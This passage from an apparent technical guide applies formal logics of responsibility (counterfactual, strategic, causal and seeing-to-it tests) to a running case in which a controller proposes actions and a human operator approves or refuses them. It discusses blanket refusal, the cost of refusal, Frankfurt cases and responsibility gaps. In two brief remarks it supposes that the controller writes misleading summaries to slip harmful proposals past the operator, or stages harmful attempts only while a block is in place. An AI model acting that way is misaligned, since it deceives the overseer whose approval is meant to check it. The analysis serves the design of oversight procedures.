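Baier and colleagues require the strategy to succeed from *every* point in the agent's information set. "Stop A" fails at FAULT-B and "stop B" fails at FAULT-A, so the operator is not responsible. Tossing a coin doesn't help either, because the definition allows random strategies but requires every course of events that the strategy permits to avoid the harm.

One of their examples shows that an agent's responsibility can depend on what it sees. Player 1 chooses between two modes. In mode A, players 2 and 3 each choose a side of a coin without seeing the other's choice. In mode B, chance tosses a coin, and player 3 sees the result before choosing a side. Player 3 has the same two moves in both modes, but if the sides don't match, player 3 alone is responsible in mode B, while no single player is responsible in mode A.

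The definition by Naumov and Tao is recursive, like the win-set rules. For an agent a and a set X of end points, they build up the set of points at which a has the *epistemic ability* to secure X, meaning the ability to do so with what a knows:

- *End points.* Every end point in X belongs to the set.
- *Known move.* A point belongs to the set if a single move by a leads into the set from every point that a cannot distinguish from it.
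- *Any move.* A point belongs to the set if every move by a at that point leads into the set.

The operator of the two lines is not responsible under this definition. The operator has no known move, because no single button works at both points. The any-move rule does not apply either, because at each point one of the buttons leads to harm.

| Definition | Where the strategy has to work | Is the operator responsible? |
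|---|---|---|
| Yazdanpanah and colleagues | the actual state | yes |
| Baier and colleagues | every point in the information set | no |
| Naumov and Tao | determined by the recursive rules | no |

The stricter definitions suit an investigation better, since "I had no way of knowing which one" is a good excuse. The ordinary win set is still worth calculating because it helps show what the operator lacked. Naumov and Tao prove that any point where an agent has epistemic ability is also in the agent's ordinary win set. If a point is in the win set but the operator lacks epistemic ability there, the operator needs more information, and a better alarm would help. If the point isn't in the win set, the operator needs another control or more time.

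### Why the recursive definition has a third rule

The any-move rule deals with agents who forget. In this invented case, an operator recognises a harmful payment at the end of a shift and can release it or defer it until morning:

```
EVENING (operator moves)
 ├─ release ──> LOGIN-1 ── any move ──> HARM
 └─ defer ────> LOGIN-2 ── any move ──> REVIEW (operator moves)

├─ refuse ───> REFUSED

└─ approve ──> HARM
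```

By morning the operator has forgotten what they did, so LOGIN-1 and LOGIN-2 look the same to them. The login page offers a choice between two views, and both lead to the same next point. At REVIEW the operator sees a clear warning that the payment is harmful.

Without the any-move rule, LOGIN-2 stays out of the set. No move there is a known move, because the operator might be at LOGIN-1, where every move ends in harm. EVENING then stays out too, so an operator who released the payment would escape responsibility, even though they knew in the evening that deferring it would let them refuse it in the morning. The any-move rule adds LOGIN-2 because every move there leads to REVIEW. Deferring is then a known move at EVENING, and the operator is responsible for releasing the payment.

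The case in Naumov and Tao works the same way. An agent can choose a move that will leave her "confused", knowing that anything she does while confused will lead to a point where she again knows how to succeed. They see a similar loss of memory in procedures that tell people to ignore something, as when a judge tells a jury to disregard a witness.

The any-move rule matters because it lets the calculation continue back to earlier decisions, such as the one at EVENING. The point it adds is never needed to establish responsibility, because every move from that point leads into the set, so the next point on the path is also in the set and is enough.

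Baier and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that no agent forgets anything (*perfect recall*). Under this assumption, LOGIN-1 and LOGIN-2 cannot look the same. An operator who saw a warning last week and forgot it therefore still counts as knowing about it. This may be fair if the operator could have made a note, but it is harsh if hundreds of warnings arrived that week.

### The blanket-refusal problem

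If the operator of the two production lines has a third button that stops both, they have a uniform strategy against the harm, because the button works at both FAULT-A and FAULT-B. If they press "stop B" instead and line A injures somebody, they are responsible under all three definitions. Naumov and Tao make the same change to Drawing Straws, in a proof about responsibility gaps, by letting Bob give up the seat. Bob now has a move that guarantees he loses, so he is responsible for winning if he draws the winning straw. He is still not responsible for losing if he draws the other one.

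Every approval right with a final refusal includes a button of this kind, because the operator can refuse everything. Here is the running case with two kinds of proposal:

```
START (controller moves)
 ├─ useful proposal ───> REVIEW-1  (operator moves)
 │                        ├─ approve ──> DONE      useful action happens
 │                        └─ refuse ───> LOST      useful action blocked
 └─ harmful proposal ──> REVIEW-2  (operator moves)
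                          ├─ approve ──> HARM
                          └─ refuse ───> REFUSED   harm prevented
```

The assumptions are that the two proposals look the same, that the operator cannot find out more, and that nobody can override a refusal.

Suppose the operator approves a harmful proposal. The strategy "always refuse" would have prevented the harm from either point, so the operator is responsible under all three definitions, even if nothing distinguished this proposal from hundreds of useful ones. Under these definitions, not understanding a proposal never excuses an operator who sees it in time and whose refusal is final.

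The operator can't avoid responsibility by refusing either. If they block a useful proposal, they are responsible for doing so, because "always approve" was a uniform strategy that would have prevented it. They had a uniform strategy for avoiding each mistake separately, but none for avoiding both.

Some people will accept the verdict about the harm because they think that anyone who signs a document they can't read takes a risk, and that an operator who doesn't understand a proposal should say no. That view is reasonable when proposals are rare and dangerous. It is much less reasonable when an operator handles 300 routine requests a day and could avoid the risk only by not doing the job.

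### Requiring useful actions to go ahead

One fix is to widen the bad outcome from HARM to "HARM or LOST". The operator then needs a strategy that always ends in DONE or REFUSED. Refusing fails at REVIEW-1 and approving fails at REVIEW-2, so the case now has the same structure as the two production lines. The operator is no longer responsible under Baier and colleagues' definition or Naumov and Tao's, but still is under Yazdanpanah and colleagues'. Mohsen and Naumov's factories were similarly no longer responsible once "harm" meant dead fish in any lake.

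Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, states the requirement in general form for a gatekeeper who decides which programs may run. Let O be the programs that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, P the permitted programs, and A the ones it does admit. The condition is

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

The gatekeeper must admit everything obligatory and nothing forbidden, so the admitted set A must satisfy O ⊆ A ⊆ P. Refusing everything makes A empty, which satisfies A ⊆ P but not O ⊆ A, unless nothing is obligatory. Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can read the whole program but is limited by computation. The same condition applies to an operator, who is limited by missing information. If an obligatory proposal and a forbidden one look the same to the operator, no uniform strategy can satisfy the condition.

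A milder requirement would be to block only as much as is needed for safety. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes how to compute a *maximally permissive* strategy, which allows every move compatible with staying safe. Even this strategy refuses both here, because approving an unreadable proposal is never certain to be safe.

The requirement must also be one the operator can meet. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) studies agents that must reach a goal while avoiding bad states. A "shield" blocks any action that might lead to a dead end, but it cannot make the agent reach the goal. Similarly, an operator with an approval right cannot make the controller propose anything useful, so the operator's duty should be to let useful proposals through once the controller makes them.

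The objection to this repair is that it excuses too much. Suppose the useful action is sending a newsletter and the harmful one is wiping a hospital's records. If the two proposals look the same to the operator, no strategy approves the first and blocks the second, so the operator isn't responsible even after approving the wipe. Pérez-Acle's distinction between obligatory and merely permitted actions helps, because a modeller can leave the newsletter out of O. Refusing everything is then acceptable again, and the operator is responsible. But the verdict now depends on which actions are in O, and the operator's employer may be the one who chooses them.

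### Counting the cost of refusal

Another repair is to keep the original harm and limit how much the operator has to sacrifice to prevent it. *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (Cao and Naumov, 2019) attaches a cost to every action. A group is blamable at level s if the outcome happened and the group had a strategy to prevent it that cost no more than s. The paper's example is a road accident in Foshan, China, in 2011, in which 18 people passed an injured two-year-old without helping. A simplified version has three passers-by, helping costs ¥1,000, and the third arrives too late to save her. The first two are blamable at any level of ¥1,000 or more, and the third is not blamable at any level.

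For an operator, the strategy would also have to be uniform. If refusing everything costs more than the chosen limit, it no longer counts.

The modeller then has to decide how to measure the cost of prevention. Cao and Naumov use the full cost, or *absolute sacrifice*. The alternative, *relative sacrifice*, is the extra cost compared with what the person actually did. If one of the passers-by was on the way to spend ¥1,000 on a wheelchair for a sick child, giving up the wheelchair to pay for the injured girl's treatment would be a relative sacrifice of zero, which seems wrong. Relative sacrifice works better when a company spends too little on safety and spending slightly more would have prevented an accident.

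There is a further difficulty when the operator can't read the proposal. In the case that went wrong, refusing would have cost nothing, because there was no useful action to lose. The operator couldn't know that, so the fair measure is the cost they should have expected. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use expected costs. They compare the chosen action a with an alternative b:

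degree of blame = δ × (N − extra cost of b) / N

Here δ is how much more likely a made the bad outcome than b would have. The extra cost of b counts as zero if b has a lower cost than a. N is a number larger than any cost, and a larger N makes cost matter less. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but the enormous cost of the alternative can bring Bob's blame close to zero.

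Suppose that 1 in 100 proposals is harmful and that refusing a useful one loses €500. Approving raises the probability of harm from 0 to 0.01, and the expected cost of refusing is 0.99 × €500 = €495. With N = 1,000, the degree of blame is 0.01 × (1,000 − 495)/1,000, or about 0.005. With N = 10,000, it is about 0.0095.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective. The formula also ignores the size of the harm, which is a more serious problem for operators. In this example, the degree of blame can't exceed 0.01, whether the harmful action loses €600 or destroys the hospital's records. A company can also reduce its operators' blame under the formula by punishing them for refusals, since punishment raises the cost of refusing.

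In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) treats such costs as relevant to blame rather than to responsibility. This seems better, because a high cost of refusing doesn't reduce the operator's power to refuse, but it may be a good reason not to blame them.

### Requiring evidence of danger

A third approach holds the operator responsible only if they had evidence that this particular proposal was dangerous. It fits the principle, discussed in *Luck's Mischief* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), that people are blameworthy for an action only if it was morally reasonable to expect them not to do it.

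The test needs a probability threshold, such as "the harm was more likely than not", as well as the operator's beliefs. On Beckers' account, an agent should choose the action that makes the bad outcome least likely and, where possible, also minimise the probability of causing it. Refusing always makes harm less likely than approving does, even if only one proposal in a million is harmful, so without a threshold the operator would still have to refuse every proposal.

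Any such threshold favours operators who never open the details of a proposal, because they never have evidence against it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner address this by using the probabilities that the agent *should* have had. They imagine a doctor who honestly believes that a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read a warning about patients with heart conditions. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) likewise distinguishes what an agent could or should have known from what they could not possibly have known. But it then assumes that everyone knows the consequences of every combination of actions, so its formal account doesn't cover unreadable proposals.

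A game tree can use a move to represent part of what the operator should have known. Suppose the operator can "open details" at REVIEW-1 and REVIEW-2, and that this leads to two points the operator can tell apart. The operator can then avoid both mistakes with a uniform strategy of opening the details, then approving the useful proposal and refusing the harmful one. An operator who approves without looking is then responsible even if the bad outcome is defined as "HARM or LOST". The modeller should include this move only if the operator had time to read the details and could have understood them.

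If there are no further details to open, the threshold should depend on the stakes. Let p be the probability of harm given what the operator could see, H the size of the harm, and B the benefit of a useful action. Refusing has the better expected result when pH > (1 − p)B, which is the same as

p > B / (B + H)

With B = €500 and H = €100,000, the threshold is about 0.5%, so an operator facing a 1% risk should refuse, even though the proposal is almost certainly useful. If H is only €10,000, the threshold rises to about 4.8%, and approving at a 1% risk is reasonable. Under a fixed threshold of 50%, the operator would be excused for approving in both cases.

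This calculation needs a probability that few companies have measured, and it puts injuries and lost business on the same scale. The controller may also be able to influence p. If it writes the summary the operator reads, it can keep p below the threshold by making a harmful proposal look ordinary. An operator who approves at a 1% risk when H is €10,000 could still have prevented the harm by refusing, even though the formula shows they had good reason to approve.

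An investigator can therefore run the same ability test twice, once for HARM and once for "HARM or LOST". If the operator had a uniform strategy that avoided HARM but none that avoided both HARM and LOST, the investigator should report that the operator could have prevented the harm, but only by refusing every proposal that looked like this one. Whoever decides about blame can then consider whether the operator should have done that, given the risk and what would have been lost by refusing.

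## Choose the test of responsibility: ability to prevent, causation or seeing to it

Most verdicts so far have rested on preventive ability, the power to rule an outcome out whatever the others do. Two other tests, causation and seeing to it, are in common use. An agent causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different had the agent acted differently while everyone else acted the same. An agent sees to an outcome if it makes that outcome certain. All three tests give the same result for an operator who refuses a proposal, but they give different results for an operator who approves a harmful proposal and for a controller that never makes a useful one.

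### Forward, strategic and causal responsibility

Baier and colleagues define responsibility for groups of agents, including groups of one. They treat each group as a single player whose members pool what they know. Let E be an outcome, such as harm, that is true or false at every end point.

- *Forward responsibility.* A group is forward responsible for E if it has a strategy under which no path ends in E.
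- *Strategic backward responsibility.* Take an actual path that ended in E. A group is strategically responsible if there is a point s on that path and a strategy that agrees with what the group did before s and avoids E from every point in the group's information set at s, whatever the others do.
- *Causal backward responsibility.* Now also fix the strategies that everyone was following. A group is causally responsible if it had another strategy that would have avoided E, given that the others kept to theirs and chance fell the same way.

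In each case the group must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller group within it meets the same condition. Otherwise, adding an uninvolved agent to a responsible group would create a larger group that also counts as responsible.

Forward responsibility is a power and implies no fault. An operator who can rule out a harm from the start has forward responsibility for it even if the harm never happens. For a single agent, strategic backward responsibility is counterfactual responsibility that includes the knowledge requirement. It implies causal responsibility, because a strategy that prevents the outcome whatever the others do also prevents it given what they actually did.

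The converse fails, as one of the paper's examples shows. A car accident leaves three people in urgent need of first aid, and four bystanders arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. The first and third help, the second and fourth don't, and one victim dies. The fourth bystander is strategically responsible, because helping at that point would have guaranteed that nobody died. The second is not, because even if she had helped, the last victim would have depended on someone who came later. But she is causally responsible, provided the third bystander would still have helped.

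Baier and colleagues' theorem about designers and investigators is that, if no agent forgets anything, a group is forward responsible for E if and only if it contains a strategically responsible group on every path that ends in E, and no smaller group does.

A strategy that avoids E from the root shows that the group had the power to prevent E on every path. Conversely, if the group had that power on every path that ends in E, then each such path has a first information set from which the group could have avoided E. Perfect recall guarantees that no path passes through two of these sets, so the group can combine the strategies that start from them without conflict. Every path to E passes through one of these sets, so the combined strategy avoids E.

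The proof depends on the group pooling its knowledge. Suppose one member can see which of two dangers is present, but the member who has to press the right button can't. If they couldn't share this knowledge, the group might have a strategy for each danger but no single strategy that works for both.

### Seeing to it over several steps

In STIT, an operator who approves at REVIEW sees to it that harm occurs, because that single choice guarantees the harm. Shi asks for more when a process has several steps. Agent a is responsible for seeing to φ at an end point w if:

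1. every point on the path from the root to w belongs to win_a(φ), so that a could guarantee φ from the start and never lost that ability;
2. at one of its own points on the path, a made the move that removed the last possibility of φ being false.

Condition 2 alone is known as *achievement* seeing-to-it. Exactly one agent on each path to φ meets it, unless φ was true at every end point. Shi thinks this condition gives too much credit. A doctor has a treatment that is certain to work but leaves a critically ill patient unattended for six days, then treats and cures them on the seventh. The doctor removed the last possibility of death, but doesn't deserve praise for seeing to the cure, because the patient could have died at any time in those six days. Condition 1 rules the doctor out, because the doctor gave up the ability to guarantee a cure by leaving the patient unattended.

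Here are the verdicts for the running case. "No action" means the proposed action doesn't take place, which is true at both HELD and REFUSED.

| End point | Outcome judged | Forward | Strategic backward | Causal backward | Seeing to it (Shi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | harm | controller; operator | controller; operator | controller; operator | nobody |
| REFUSED | no action | only the two together | operator | operator | operator |
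| HELD | no action | only the two together | only the two together | controller, if the operator would have approved | controller |

A semicolon means that each agent is responsible alone.

The result at HARM is "nobody" because neither the operator nor the controller meets condition 1. The operator meets condition 2, since approving removed the last safe ending, but could not have guaranteed harm at START because the controller might have held. The controller could not have guaranteed harm either, because the operator could still refuse at REVIEW.

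This verdict depends on where the modeller starts the tree. If an investigator models only the review screen, with REVIEW as the root, the operator who approves is responsible for seeing to the harm. Counterfactual responsibility is more stable, because adding earlier points to a tree can't remove a later point at which the agent had the ability to prevent the harm. Mohsen and Naumov use condition 2 alone to test for seeing to harm, which makes the operator responsible wherever the tree starts. That test seems better for approval rights, because the operator's click turns a proposal into a harmful action.

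### When doing nothing is the harm

Suppose the controller decides whether to propose a dose of medicine that a patient urgently needs. It does not propose the dose, and the patient gets worse. Nobody is counterfactually responsible for the missed dose, as with any action that the controller never proposes. If counterfactual responsibility were the only test, a controller could escape responsibility for every missed dose by never proposing one.

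However, the controller did see to it that the patient went without. It could guarantee that result from the start, and by holding, it removed the last chance of a different result. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility in Multi-Step Decision Schemes*, give the example of an athlete who sees to it that she doesn't win an Olympic gold medal by deciding not to compete, although she never had a strategy that guaranteed winning one. Similarly, if the President withholds authorisation in the missile launch procedure, nobody is counterfactually responsible for the absence of a launch, but Naumov and Tao note that the President is responsible for seeing to it.

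The result of the causal test is less certain because it depends on whether the operator would have approved a proposal. If so, a proposal would have led to the dose, and the controller is causally responsible. If not, only the controller and the operator together are causally responsible. Nobody asked the operator, so an investigator may be unable to find out which is true.

Some definitions of causation exclude inaction. In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance hold that doing nothing is not an actual cause. They accept that a doctor's absence may result in a patient's death, but treat this as a matter of strategic responsibility. By contrast, they consider a guard who loads the gun that another guard fires causally responsible. A modeller who adopts their approach can't use the causal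 test for missed doses.

### Two operators, either of whom can approve

The next case is an invention with two operators, Ana and Ben. Its assumptions are:

- The controller has already proposed a harmful action.
- Ana and Ben answer at the same time, without seeing each other's answer.
- One approval is enough for the action to go ahead, and two refusals stop it for good.
- Both know that the action is harmful and how the system treats their answers.

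| | Ben approves | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana approves** | harm | harm |
| **Ana refuses** | harm | no harm |

Ana approves, Ben refuses, and the harm follows. Neither operator had the ability to prevent the harm alone, because the other might have approved, so neither is counterfactually responsible. The controller is, because it could have held. But given Ben's refusal, the harm would not have occurred if Ana had also refused, so she is causally responsible. Ben is not, because his answer made no difference.

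Shi's test doesn't help here. Shi and Naumov acknowledge that their model can't represent simultaneous decisions and that their definitions don't work properly when agents lack information about earlier moves. Naumov and Tao define seeing to it for single-step games in *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games*. An agent sees to φ if it knows that its action guarantees φ and did not know beforehand that φ was unavoidable. Ana saw to the harm because she knew that her approval guaranteed it whatever Ben did. Ben's refusal guaranteed neither the harm nor its absence.

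If both approve, the verdicts change:

| Test | Ana approves, Ben refuses | Both approve |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | neither | neither |
| Causal | Ana | only the two together |
| Seeing to it (single step) | Ana | Ana; Ben |

Two approvals work like the firing squad in Naumov and Tao's example. No single shooter can save the prisoner, since the others may fire, so nobody is individually to blame under the ability test. But each shooter who aims and fires sees to the prisoner's death.

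In some squads, one or more shooters receive blank cartridges, and nobody in the squad knows who has them. No shooter then knows that their own shot will kill, so none of them sees to the death either. A company could create the same excuse for its operators by having the system secretly discard one of the two answers at random. The causal test is harder to get around this way. Baier and colleagues imagine ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live round. If the prisoner dies, the marksman who fired that round is causally responsible, although he could not have known he had it.

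### Frankfurt's objection

Frankfurt attacked the principle behind the ability test with cases like this one. Black wants Jones to do something and watches him make up his mind. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will step in and make him do it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, and Black never has to act. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would be if Black had not been there.

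A badly designed approval system can put an operator in a similar position. Suppose an operator willingly approves a proposal they know is harmful, unaware that a backup program would carry out the action if they refused. Refusing would not have prevented the harm, so the operator is not counterfactually responsible. The operator isn't causally responsible either, because the backup's rule stays fixed and produces the harm in any case. Under Shi's test, the controller saw to the harm, because its proposal had already made the harm inevitable. All three tests therefore excuse the operator, even though they knowingly approved the harmful action.

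One reply from defenders of the principle is that some alternative always remains. The operator couldn't prevent the harm, but could have prevented "harm that the operator approved" by refusing. If the modeller substitutes this narrower outcome in the game tree, the operator becomes counterfactually responsible for it. The philosopher John Martin Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they are substantial enough to explain why somebody is responsible.

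Robert Kane and David Widerker developed another reply, which concerns how Black knows what Jones will decide. If some earlier sign settles the decision, Jones was never free in the sense that defenders of the principle care about. If no sign settles it, Jones could still have decided otherwise before Black could stop him. This reply may work against Frankfurt's original cases, but it doesn't help with the operator. The backup needs no foresight because it waits until the operator has refused, and it only stops the refusal from having an effect.

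Naumov and Tao's single-step definition deals with the operator more directly. They considered requiring that the outcome was avoidable, but chose the weaker condition that the agent didn't know it was unavoidable. Their example is someone who shoots a terminally ill person without knowing that the victim is about to die. The operator knew that approving would lead to harm and didn't know that refusing would too, so by this definition the operator saw to the harm. If the operator had known about the backup, the operator would not have seen to it.

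Frankfurt's cases show that "not counterfactually responsible" doesn't mean "not morally responsible". Most researchers who develop these logics accept this. Naumov and Tao write that the principle of alternative possibilities has many exceptions and limitations, but that philosophers still often start from it. An investigator can use the ability test to establish what the operator could have prevented, but needs a further argument to clear the operator of blame.

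### Outcomes with more than enough causes

Another objection concerns outcomes that would have happened even without any one person's contribution. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three agents who vote by paper ballot, with the majority deciding, on whether to spare a cat's life. All three vote to kill it. Most people would hold all three responsible, although none of them could have saved the cat alone and no single vote guaranteed its death. No agent alone is causally responsible either, because changing one vote would have made no difference.

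Baier and colleagues would answer by assigning responsibility to groups. If a candidate loses an election by four votes to seven, any two of the seven could have reversed the result by voting the other way, so every such pair is causally responsible. This explains how the seven voters contributed, but it doesn't give a plain yes or no on whether any one of them is responsible.

The best-known rival is *actual causation*, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed. It uses equations that show how the value of each variable depends on others. According to Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, an event counts as a cause of an effect under three conditions:

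- Both the event and the effect happened.
- The effect depends on the event in a "what if" test, in which the analyst sets some variables by hand.
- No part of the event would meet the other two conditions by itself.

In the "what if" test, the analyst changes the suspected cause and may hold other facts fixed. The event is a *but-for* cause if the effect would not have happened without it, with no other facts held fixed. Baier, Funke and Majumdar proved that when a causal model's equations are translated into a game, causal backward responsibility matches but-for causation exactly.

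Halpern and Pearl's approach has three versions, which differ mainly in the "what if" test. When Ana and Ben both approve, the original version allows the analyst to suppose that Ben refused. Ana's approval would then have made the difference, so it is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is Ben's. In the latest version, the analyst may hold other facts only at their actual values, so Ben's approval stays in place and the cause is the two approvals together.

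Timing can make one agent's act a cause and not another's. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and breaks it. Neither throw is a but-for cause. Halpern and Pearl count only Suzy's as a cause, because the analyst can hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone didn't hit the bottle, and in that case the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw.

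Baier and colleagues object that nobody decided that Billy's stone would miss the bottle, so the miss should not affect who is responsible. They argue that if two assassins fire at the same person, we would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first. Likewise, if two operators' approvals reach the server half a second apart, network delay is a poor reason to blame one and excuse the other. But an engineer who wants to know which message released the payment needs to know which arrived first, and actual causation suits that question well.

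Baier and colleagues also think that actual causation treats some things as causes when they aren't. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. The bodyguard's friend, an assassin, then adds poison, but only because the antidote is already there, to make the bodyguard look important. Every version of Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the antidote as a cause of the person's survival, although without it there would have been no poison. Under the causal backward test, the bodyguard gets no credit. A controller could make an operator look important in the same way, by attempting harmful actions only while a block is in place.

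*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) instead tests whether an agent is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. Agent i is responsible for an outcome if there is a group of other agents, possibly empty, whose strategies don't guarantee the outcome alone but do when combined with i's. If Ana and Ben both approve, each is responsible, because either approval guarantees the harm and nothing guarantees it without one. If Ana approves and Ben refuses, only Ana is responsible. Each of the three voters in the cat example is also responsible, because two votes to kill are enough and one isn't.

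Mohsen and Naumov describe a simpler test for votes of this kind, called *best-effort responsibility*. An agent is responsible if the harm happened and the agent didn't choose the action that did most to avoid it, here a vote to spare the cat. The test works only when all the agents act once and at the same time, because it isn't clear what a "best effort" would be in a process with several steps.

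### Judging people by plans they never carried out

Mu and Najib's test works well for the cat but has a problem in the running case. Suppose the controller holds and the operator, if asked, would have refused. The operator's plan to refuse alone guarantees that no action takes place, so the operator counts as responsible for the inaction, despite having received no proposal and done nothing.

Under *strategic seeing-to-it*, agents commit to a strategy at the start and an investigator judges them by it. In the Montana clemency procedure, suppose the Board denies a petition that the Governor would have rejected anyway. The Governor's strategy guaranteed that the prisoner stayed in jail, so on this view the Governor saw to it. Shi objects that this punishes "thoughtcrime". Shi and Naumov make the same point from law, where a crime commonly requires a guilty act as well as a guilty mind. As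 with strategic STIT, the events also don't reveal what the Governor would have done.

Shi's definition avoids both problems. Condition 1 depends on what the agent could have guaranteed, whatever it was planning, and condition 2 requires an actual move. The path that events took is enough to check both.

The objection also applies to the causal test, because its result for a controller that holds depends on what the operator would have answered. Baier and colleagues concede that fixing everybody's strategy might seem far-fetched, but they argue that many scenarios naturally determine these strategies.

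The seriousness of the problem depends on whose unexecuted plan the investigator needs. Shi accepts that the strategies of pre-programmed autonomous agents are sometimes observable. To find out what the controller would have done after a refusal, engineers may be able to rerun its software with that input, provided it behaves predictably. They can't do this with a human operator, and people asked after an accident what they would have done have an incentive to give a flattering answer. The problem disappears when Ana and Ben answer at the same time, because both answers are on record and neither person's plan depended on the other's answer.

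### Why one test cannot replace the other

It would be convenient if an investigator could run one test and work out the result of the other from it. In single-step games this is possible in one direction. Write C_a φ for "a is counterfactually responsible for φ" and S_a φ for "a is responsible for seeing to φ". Naumov and Tao proved that

C_a φ ↔ φ ∧ S_a ¬S_a ¬φ

The right-hand side means that φ is true and that a saw to it that a did not see to not-φ. An agent can see to something only if it might have been otherwise, so a must have had an action that would have guaranteed not-φ and chosen a different one. This is what the ability test requires. Naumov and Tao also proved that no formula defines seeing to it in terms of the ability to prevent.

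Shi proved that neither form can be defined through the other in games with several steps. A game with a dispatcher shows why counterfactual responsibility can't be defined through seeing to it. The dispatcher passes a case to either Ana or Ben, and whoever receives it decides whether p is true. At the start, none of the three can guarantee p or guarantee not-p, so Condition 1 always fails and nobody is ever responsible for seeing to p or not-p. Any formula built from p, "not", "and" and S can then pick out only four sets of end points: those where p is true, those where it is false, all of them and none. But Ana is counterfactually responsible for p only at the end point where she received the case and chose p, and no such formula can pick out that end point alone.

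For the other direction, Shi uses a long game in which two agents take turns to stop or continue. If the game stops at the first turn or continues to the end, p is false. If it stops anywhere else, p is true. Suppose a moves first. Then a is responsible for seeing to p if a stops at the third turn but not if b stops at the second, because in each case the agent who stops settles that p is true. A formula that uses C can distinguish these two endings only by working back from the end of the game, and each C takes it back at most one step. So for any formula, Shi can build a game long enough that the formula fails to distinguish them.

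A company that stores only the results of one test can't recover the results of the other later, so it has to keep the tree and the path.

### Which test for which purpose

A designer needs the forward test because there is no path to inspect yet, and should not accept a weaker one if the operator must be able to rule out a harm.

If an operator's job or reputation is at stake, strategic backward responsibility is the fairest starting point. It requires a strategy that the operator could have followed with the information they had, and the verdict doesn't depend on what others happened to choose. But it excuses too many people when several share a decision. Ana knowingly approved a harmful action that Ben had refused, and a company that reported only that she lacked preventive ability would mislead its readers.

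The causal test is the right one for finding whose different choice would have changed the result, for example when deciding what to repair. It does not depend on what people knew. The two walkers who bump into each other are both causally responsible, although neither could have known which way to step. The test is therefore a poor basis for blame, but it is still useful for redesigning the procedure so that nobody has to guess.

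The seeing-to-it test matters most when the harm is an omission, such as a missed dose or an alarm that a controller never passed on. For approvals, condition 2 alone identifies the operator whose approval made the harm certain. When several people each did enough to cause the harm, Mu and Najib's test or best-effort responsibility identifies each of them, as long as the investigator knows what each person did and doesn't have to guess their plans.

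An investigator can also combine tests. Mohsen and Naumov consider a "bimodal" test, under which an agent is responsible if it could have prevented the harm or if it removed the last harmless possibility. On any path, this adds at most one agent to those who are counterfactually responsible. In the running case, at least one agent is then responsible at every end point, including the controller at HELD. Karimian and colleagues instead combine causal and strategic conditions to obtain stronger forms of responsibility. A broad test suits a company deciding whose decisions to review after an accident, but disciplining somebody calls for a stricter one.

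## Find outcomes for which nobody, or more than one agent, is responsible

A modeller can apply a test of responsibility to every end point of the tree before the procedure runs, and count the responsible agents at each one. A procedure is *gap-free* if at least one agent is responsible at every end point, and *diffusion-free* if no end point has more than one. This section uses the counterfactual test unless stated otherwise. Under that test, the running case is neither gap-free nor diffusion-free, and theorems from 2025 show that this is hard to avoid.

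### Three people for a launch, nobody for its absence

The launch procedure for Minuteman II missiles has both faults. Naumov and Tao draw it as a tree with two decision points:

```
ORDER (President moves)
 ├─ withhold ───> NO ORDER      no launch
 └─ authorise ──> KEYS          (both officers move at once)
                   ├─ both turn ──> LAUNCH
                   └─ otherwise ──> NOT TURNED   no launch
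```

| Person | Can force "no launch" from | Can force a launch from |
|---|---|---|
| President | ORDER, NO ORDER, NOT TURNED | LAUNCH |
| Each officer | ORDER, KEYS, NO ORDER, NOT TURNED | LAUNCH |

If a missile launch requires an order from the President and a key turned by each of two officers, all three people are responsible for a launch, but nobody is responsible if there is no launch. A President who withholds the order could not have guaranteed a launch, since the officers might not have turned their keys. An officer who doesn't turn a key could not have guaranteed one either, since the other officer might have done the same. Naumov and Tao imagine a country under nuclear attack whose President fails to order retaliation, and find nobody counterfactually responsible for the failure to retaliate.

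Whether this counts as a fault depends on which outcomes need a responsible agent. *Responsible Mechanism Design* (Naumov, 2026) considers only undesirable outcomes and treats the launch as the undesirable one, so it classes the same procedure as gap-free. That narrower definition is probably enough for screening payments for fraud, but if the action is giving a dose of medicine, a modeller should also count the outcome in which the dose is not given.

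### Gap-free procedures need someone who can decide alone

An agent is a *dictator* at a point if they can force either outcome from there. The word is misleading, because this power may cover only one minor decision. Naumov and Tao call a procedure an *elected dictatorship* if every path from the root to an end point passes through a point where somebody is a dictator. Different paths can have different dictators. They proved that a yes/no procedure with perfect information is gap-free exactly when it is an elected dictatorship.

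Even if some paths contain a dictator, there can be outcomes on other paths for which nobody is responsible. In one example, a Republican and a Democratic senator vote by paper ballot, and the Vice President breaks a tie. If the senators disagree, the Vice President can force either result and is responsible for it. If they agree, nobody is responsible, because neither senator could have forced the opposite result alone.

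In another example, a dean can decide a question or refer it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. The committee members are never responsible for the outcome, but the dean is responsible even for decisions the committee makes, because the dean could have forced either answer at the start. A manager who delegates an unpopular decision in this way therefore remains responsible for it.

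One half of the proof shows that if an agent on the path could have forced either outcome, they are responsible for the one that happened, because they could have forced the other.

For the other half, suppose that a procedure is gap-free but has a path without a dictator.

1. Somebody is responsible at the end of this path, so somebody on it could force an outcome. Take the earliest point where anyone can, and suppose Ana can force "no" there. She can't also force "yes", because the path has no dictator.
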